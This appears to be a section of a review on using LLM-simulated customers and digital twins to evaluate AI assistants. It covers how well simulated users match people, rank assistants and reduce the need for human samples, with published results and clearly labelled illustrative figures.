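
### Attempts to repair the simulated customer

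Since the differences are known, the obvious remedy is to describe them in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried this on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
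| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that change strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome gap (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to reveal all its information. But it also doubled the customer's uncertainty, which had been about right, and widened the outcome gap. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a small first attempt and don't conclude that prompting can't work.

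Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had more success with an automated search. An LLM repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas for the simulated customers. The search favours versions that produce conversations a classifier mistakes for human ones and that cover the variety found among people. In a blind test, judges took the resulting customers for human 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the standard simulated customer. In live chats with 36 people, an assistant trained partly on these customers solved 36.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 29.5 per cent for one trained only on standard ones.

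But sounding human did not bring the success rate closer to the human one. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several kinds of simulated customer with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues. With each of three LLMs, the evolved personas produced a success rate further from the human one than the standard prompt did. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 9 points for the standard prompt and 22 for the evolved personas. Kantharuban and Mueller were promoting a rival method, but their own personas didn't consistently beat the standard prompt on this measure either. They suggest that a persona can make the customer behave more like a human but also change the task's difficulty or how much the customer cooperates, which moves the outcomes further from the human ones.

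### When the customer and the database disagree

The human success rate depends on τ-bench's automatic check, and participants often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. On these figures, participants were no more likely to judge a conversation successful if it passed the check than if it failed.

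Zhou and colleagues blame the check, which accepts only one final state of the database, although a customer might be happy with another solution, and gives a completed request the same score as a correct refusal. Later audits also found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. But customers can also be mistaken. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way may not notice that the assistant has sent it to the wrong card, and participants acting out a role had no money at stake.

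*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) also found hardly any relationship between satisfaction and task success, with a correlation of −0.15, in conversations from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. A simulated customer may therefore have to match people both in what it leads the assistant to do and in how it rates the result. LLMs are not good at matching people's ratings. On a three-point scale of how human the assistant seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.1 points above the participants', although it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the assistant had completed the task.

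### Customers in four countries

The human success rate also depends on who the people are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. They divided the Americans by dialect and age, and most of the resulting groups had about 40 members.

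They also ran all 115 shopping tasks with different LLMs as the customer. The same assistant solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks by running each shopping task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, then picking three tasks for each number of successes from none to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is 50 per cent by design. The table compares this rate with the human rates. The last column is the average absolute gap between the simulated and human rates across the six levels of simulated success.

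| Participants | Success rate | Average gap by difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall rate is within a point of the simulated one, but at a given level of difficulty the two typically differ by almost 12 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated rate is more than ten points too high. The difference between the two dialect groups remains after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, one group was all White and the other all Black, so dialect may not be the only cause. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

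Across all the American participants, success rates with simulated customers were too low on some tasks and too high on others. People succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where the simulated customers never did, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where the simulated customers succeeded in three runs out of five.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. When the simulated rate is zero, people can't do worse, and a task that failed five times might have succeeded on a sixth run. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, those with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14 per cent of the time in new runs, and those with three successes about 57 per cent. Luck could then account for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. With three tasks at each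 level, one unusual task could also have a large effect.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. When the customers were people, the customer alone was responsible for 62 per cent of the failures and the assistant alone for 24 per cent. With simulated customers, the figures were 40 and 49 per cent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the assistant's mistakes and might neglect how it copes with customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

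### How errors cancel

The following figures are invented, but the errors resemble those in the study:

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Success with people | Success with simulated customers | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Moderate | 40% | 45% | 60% | +15 |
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 |

The overall rates are identical, but the average absolute error is 12 points. The overall rates match only while the mix of tasks stays the same. If 60 per cent of requests from a shop's customers are hard, 20 per cent moderate and 20 per cent easy, the assistant will succeed with 42 per cent of people, but the simulation predicts 33 per cent.

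Errors that cancel out also make the simulation harder to improve. If a developer corrects the error on hard tasks, raising the simulated success rate on them from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall simulated rate becomes 55.5 per cent, which is six points too high. A developer who keeps the version whose overall rate is closest to the real one will therefore reject the corrected version, even though it is better.

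Comparing success rates at each level of difficulty exposes these errors, but errors can also cancel within a level. Comparing outcomes task by task, as Kantharuban and Mueller did, is stricter. Their measure averages a score for agreement on successes and a score for agreement on failures, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini with the standard prompt had an overall success rate within 9 points of the human one, but its agreement score was only 0.56. That is close to the score of about 0.50 it would have received if it had succeeded at the same overall rate on tasks picked at random. The achievable maximum is below 1, because two people given the same task don't always get the same result.

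### Keeping to the script

A simulated customer can also fail by not following its instructions, which is a separate problem from realism. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in their own benchmark, *τ²-Bench*. The simulated customer made errors in 40 per cent of the shopping conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12 per cent. In the newer telecom tasks, where the customer operates a simulated phone whose state limits what it can do, the figures were 16 and 6 per cent.

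*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) turned this into a test. For each of 375 tasks, an LLM used the customer's private instructions to write several criteria, such as not inventing facts and waiting for the assistant to ask before giving information. A simulated customer passes a conversation only if it meets every criterion. Seven LLMs played the customer, and GPT-5.5 was always the assistant.

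The assistant's average score ranged from 64 to 80 per cent depending on who played the customer. On the airline tasks it ranged from 64 to 92 per cent. In *XYEval* (2026), five leading assistants scored between 84 and 90 per cent on airline tasks. The choice of simulated customer can therefore change a score far more than the choice among leading assistants does, but this alone doesn't show whether simulated customers rank assistants correctly.

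The customer broke its instructions in 24.4 per cent of the conversations where the assistant succeeded. The most common mistake was giving information too early, as when a telecom customer opened with a name and phone number. The assistant's success rate with these customers was only 4 points lower on average, and it was higher in more than half of the comparisons. But when the assistant succeeded with them, it made about one fewer tool call, so it got the same score for less work. Customers strayed from their goal much less often, but when they did, the success rate fell by 52 points.

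So some faults change the success rate a lot and others hardly affect it, which may help explain why it was so weakly related to human-like behaviour among Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators. For example, an assistant usually makes the same change to the database whether it receives the order number in the first message or has to ask for it.

The instruction-following scores can miss errors, and the same LLM wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. In 54 telecom conversations, the customer failed to carry out a required action on the phone, yet 23 of these met every criterion. All seven LLMs scored lowest in telecom, although Barres and colleagues had found the fewest customer errors there. The two counts use different definitions of an error, so a claim that a simulated customer is reliable means little without the definition.

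Jain and Sandhu stress that they measure whether the simulated customer follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a person, and these aims can conflict. People misread instructions, forget part of a request and give up early. A simulated customer with a perfect score would do none of this, so testing an assistant only on such customers would leave out the mistakes that caused most of the failures with people in Seshadri and colleagues' sample.

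## When simulated users can rank assistants or stretch a small human sample

A developer choosing between two assistants needs to know which would serve people better, and simulated customers might rank them correctly without resembling any actual person. If they raise every assistant's success rate by 12 points, the ranking is still correct even though every score is too high. The τ-bench studies can't show whether this happens, because Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each had people talk to only one assistant, but two other studies used several assistants.

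### Four chatbots and 530 people

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots side by side and ranked them without knowing which was which. All four came from Meta's Llama family. The first was unmodified, the second had a description of the participant in its prompt, the third was trained on the pooled preferences of a large group, and the fourth was also trained to use each participant's own past ratings.

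GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values. In one version it held its own conversations with the chatbots, and in the other it read the participant's conversations. The table also compares participants' rankings with their own scores for the same chatbots.

| Who ranks the chatbots | Picks the participant's favourite | Agreement with the participant's ranking (τ) | Correlation with people's overall preferences |
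|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40% | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| The same participant | 69% | 0.57 | – |

τ is the share of chatbot pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.11 means that about 56 per cent of pairs agreed, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The simulated participants who held their own conversations therefore predicted individuals' rankings poorly, but their overall ranking of the four chatbots matched people's. The simulated participants who read the human participants' conversations swapped the top two, but people hardly distinguished between those two either.

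Individual errors average out over 1,855 sets of rankings as long as they don't favour a particular chatbot. For example, a chatbot's position on the screen swayed the simulated participants much more than it swayed people, but Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so this bias helped each chatbot about equally. Shuffling can't correct for the simulated participants valuing friend-like behaviour less than people did, which would put a friendlier chatbot at a disadvantage. That error was too small to change the order here, but with only four chatbots, a random order would match people's one time in 24.

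### Tutors and writing assistants

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared nine assistants on longer tasks. They paid 107 people to solve a maths problem with an AI tutor or to write an email, blog post or story with an AI writing assistant. The 909 conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes each. Afterwards, people rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks with the same assistants, and a separate call to GPT-4o rated each assistant.

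In maths, GPT-4o's messages averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people's. To make the simulated users more realistic, Dou and colleagues gave them profiles that an LLM had extracted from the real conversations. A profile can describe what a person knows or wants, how they write, and how they interact, such as how often they ask for clarification. Interaction style alone worked best in maths, and the full profile worked best for documents.

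| Rank correlation with human ratings | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths, interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The paper's main result, a correlation of at least 0.7 on both tasks, comes from the middle column. Each of the 27 groups is one assistant at one level of difficulty or with one type of document. A developer choosing an assistant would care more about the last column. In maths, the crude simulated student ranked the tutors at least as well as the refined one.

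People gave seven of the nine writing assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, from 51 conversations each, so the order among those seven may be mostly chance. If so, no simulator could reproduce it, which may explain the low rank correlation of 0.37. The simulated users did identify the two weak assistants, both from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, and the correlation is 0.93 when calculated from the ratings instead of the ranks. Using the full profile also improved the ranking of assistants by the quality of the finished documents, raising that rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.90.

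Disagreement between people helps explain the low correlations for single conversations. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 42 per cent gave ratings more than a point apart.

The profiles may make the simulated users seem more accurate than they are. Each profile comes from a conversation with the assistant under test and records how the person expressed emotion and confidence. If a bad tutor frustrates a student, the student's profile may therefore record that frustration, which could lower the simulated rating of that tutor. Dou and colleagues avoid this in a later test of 18 assistants by using the same set of profiles for all of them. But no participant had rated GPT-5 or the other newer assistants in that test, so the ranking of these assistants depends on the simulated users being as accurate with them as with the older ones.

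### When a ranking survives

Let H_A and H_B be the success rates of assistants A and B with people, and let e_A and e_B be the number of points that the simulation adds to each. The simulated lead of A over B is then

(H_A − H_B) + (e_A − e_B).

If the simulation's error is the same for both assistants, it cancels, and both the order and the size of the lead are correct. If the errors differ by less than the real lead, the order is still correct.

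Suppose assistant A asks users good questions and assistant B doesn't. Suppose also that half of people volunteer details such as an order number, while the other half wait for the assistant to ask. Among simulated users, 95 per cent volunteer them.

| | Success when users volunteer details | Success when they don't | With people | With simulated users | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
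| A | 78% | 70% | 74% | 77.6% | +3.6 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 78.0% | +18.0 |

A leads by 14 points with people, but B leads by 0.4 points in the simulation. An ordinary benchmark couldn't detect a lead that small, so a developer would probably call it a tie. If B is a cheaper version of A, the developer would then switch to B and lose the customers who don't volunteer details.

The order is fairly robust in this example. If 80 per cent of simulated users volunteered details, A would still lead by 76.4 to 72, and the order changes only above 93.75 per cent. However, developers often compare versions that differ much less than A and B. The simulation's errors for two similar versions are probably similar, but the versions' real success rates are probably close too, so a small difference between the errors can reverse the order.

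This error is also easy to correct. Within each column, the simulated users succeed exactly as often as people do, and the only problem is that too many of them volunteer details. A developer who knows from customer records that half of people volunteer details can weight the two columns equally and get 74 and 60. This correction works only for differences that someone has thought to measure, and only if the simulated users in each group resemble the people in it.

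A more general check is whether simulated users react to a worse assistant as people do. *ConvApparel*, which presents a dataset of people's conversations with AI shopping assistants, tests this by pairing a worse assistant with a simulated shopper trained only on conversations with a good one. The paper reports that the simulated shopper's behaviour changed much as real shoppers' did.

### Behaving like a customer and sounding like one

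*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM customers with the specific people they simulated. Forty participants each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as finding a sharp monitor for $400. The LLM Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as each participant's "digital twin", using that participant's answers to a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits.

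The twins sent about as many messages as people (2.1 per session against 1.9) and gave Rufus similar ratings on most questions. They also scored 0.9 out of 1 for matching people's decisions on whether to buy, but all the participants bought something, so a program that always bought would have done at least as well. Twins chose the same product as their human counterparts in only 1.3 per cent of sessions, which may not be a failure, since two people shopping for a monitor would often choose different ones too. A clearer difference is that the twins' choices were less varied, with 45 per cent duplicates compared with 23 per cent among people.

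The twins rarely reported anything negative, and complaints are what somebody trying to improve Rufus would miss most. One human participant, for example, was annoyed that Rufus kept suggesting clothes for the wrong sex. The study's comparison of Rufus with ordinary search is the closest it comes to a ranking. But Sun and colleagues write in one place that the twins preferred Rufus more strongly than people did, and in another they write the reverse.

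*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure only how human a simulated user sounds, not whether the assistant succeeds. Six LLMs played the user in 795 conversations that people had held. An LLM judge compared the simulated messages with the real ones, and a program measured how varied the words were. The judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet the most human-like, but in one of the four datasets every LLM used a narrower vocabulary than people did.

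Scores depended heavily on which LLM did the judging. On one measure, the same simulated user scored from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges. The main judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, was also one of the two winners, but its scores correlated with those of human raters (0.53 to 0.70, depending on the measure and dataset).

Even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a simulated user can rank assistants. Hathidara and colleagues had the assistant follow the original conversation so that the simulated and real users faced the same situations. This makes the comparison of their messages fairer, but it also prevents the new directions a conversation takes when a developer tests a different assistant.

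*SimulatorArena* provides direct evidence that simulated users can seem more human without their ratings matching human ratings more closely. In maths, the simulated students that an LLM judge found hardest to tell from people had a profile of the person's writing style and a limit on message length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings across the 27 groups. Students with the interaction-style profile were easier to recognise as simulated, but their ratings had a correlation of 0.77.

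### Correcting the average with a small human sample

Developers who need the actual success rate, not just a ranking, can use prediction-powered inference to combine many simulated conversations with a few human ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. It resembles an older technique from survey sampling, and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) applies it to AI evaluation.

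Suppose an assistant solves 75 per cent of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On a further 100 tasks, which both people and simulated users attempt, it solves 62 per cent with people and 74 per cent with simulated users. The method adds the average gap on the shared tasks to the simulated average:

75 + (62 − 74) = 63 per cent.

The same sum can be written as 62 + (75 − 74). This starts from the human result and uses the simulation only to add one point, because the 100 shared tasks seem to have been slightly harder than usual. If the simulated users were 30 points too easy to serve instead of 12, both simulated figures would rise by the same amount and the answer would still be 63. The shared tasks have to be a random sample of all the tasks.

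So a small human sample removes the bias, however large it is. Whether the simulation also makes the estimate more precise depends on how well it predicts which tasks will fail with people. Let σ_H and σ_S be the standard deviations of the human and simulated results across tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between them. With n shared tasks and N simulated ones, the standard error is the square root of

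(σ_H² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Hσ_S)/n + σ_S²/N.

With 100 human conversations and no simulation, the standard error would be 4.9 points. The simulation can make it worse, because the simulated results bring their own noise. A refined version of the method guards against this by giving the simulated figures a weight λ between 0 and 1, so that the estimate becomes 62 + λ(75 − 74). Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the formula for its precision. With the best λ, the squared standard error is that of the human sample alone multiplied by

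1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N).

For the example, the two formulas give these results:

| Task-level correlation | Standard error, simple version (points) | Standard error, weighted version (points) | Human conversations needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 129 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 205 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the simple version is no better than using people alone, and the weighted version saves 29 human conversations. At 0.75, the simulation is worth as much as doubling the human sample. But 0.75 is nearly the highest correlation possible when the two success rates are 62 and 74 per cent. The assistant would have to succeed with the simulated user on almost every task where it had succeeded with a person. The results would then differ on only 12 of the 100 tasks, compared with about 23 at a correlation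 of 0.5.

Simulated customers on τ-bench probably fall far short of this. Kantharuban and Mueller measured how well GPT-5.4 mini agreed with people task by task. Their result corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1, which would save one human conversation in a hundred.

In *SimulatorArena*, simulated users with the best profiles gave single conversations ratings that had a correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings. At the paper's prices for maths tutoring, a human conversation cost $5.33 and a simulated one $0.09. With 100 human conversations, adding 200 simulated ones for $18 would improve the estimate as much as adding 12 human ones for $64. Another 800 simulated conversations would cost $72 and improve it only as much as five more human ones, which would cost $27. LLM prices have fallen since, but even unlimited free simulation would be worth only 19 extra human conversations. The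 0.4 correlation is also somewhat generous, because it covers nine assistants and partly reflects agreement between people and simulated users on which assistants are bad.

Each assistant needs its own human sample. In the invented example of A and B, the correction for A is −3.6 points. A developer who also applied it to B would estimate B's success rate at 74.4 per cent instead of 60, and A and B would still appear tied.

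### Digital twins of real people

Similarly, researchers hope to use fewer human participants in surveys and experiments by simulating specific individuals as "twins". They then need to know whether a twin can predict which people will differ from the average, and in which direction.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported the best-known results in 2024. They built twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the twins' accuracy was 85 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. Twins in another dataset, based on more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans, reached 88 per cent on a similar measure.

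Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a twin would be if it guessed. Peng and colleagues invited people from the second dataset to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. They gave the LLM different amounts of information about these people. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where error is measured as a share of the answer scale.

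| What the LLM knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without an LLM | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding the 500 answers to basic demographics barely improved accuracy. It raised the correlation, but only to 0.20. Under the formula for the weighted version, twins with that correlation add the equivalent of at most four extra participants per hundred.

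Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everybody agrees with. It has to predict which people agree more than others to reduce the number of participants a study needs.

The twins' averages were also inaccurate, differing from people's by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues equate this to the error from surveying about ten people. Simulating thousands more twins wouldn't help, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias.

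Wang, Hunt and colleagues used the same 2,000 or so people to compare individual and aggregate accuracy in 12 classic experiments. Each experiment measures how much a change in the question shifts people's answers. The table shows three of these experiments, with effects in standard deviations. The correlation is between the answers of twins and people who saw the same version of the question.

| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation | Most the twins could add per 100 people |
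|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (describing the same options as gains or losses) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Anchoring (mentioning an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0 |
| Proportion dominance (saving a larger share of those at risk) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 7 |

In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the human effect fairly well, but their answers didn't help predict which people would answer above or below the average. A human sample can't supply that missing correlation, so the twins couldn't replace a single participant. In the proportion experiment, the twins' effect went in the wrong direction, but they were the most useful of all 12 sets because their answers did help predict individual differences, and a human sample can correct a wrong average.

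Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. Even with unlimited twins, researchers would need a correlation above 0.32 to replace a tenth of the participants without losing precision, and above 0.71 to replace half. Wang, Hunt and colleagues also tried newer LLMs and fuller descriptions of each person in a study of political attitudes, where knowing somebody's party should help. These changes improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.
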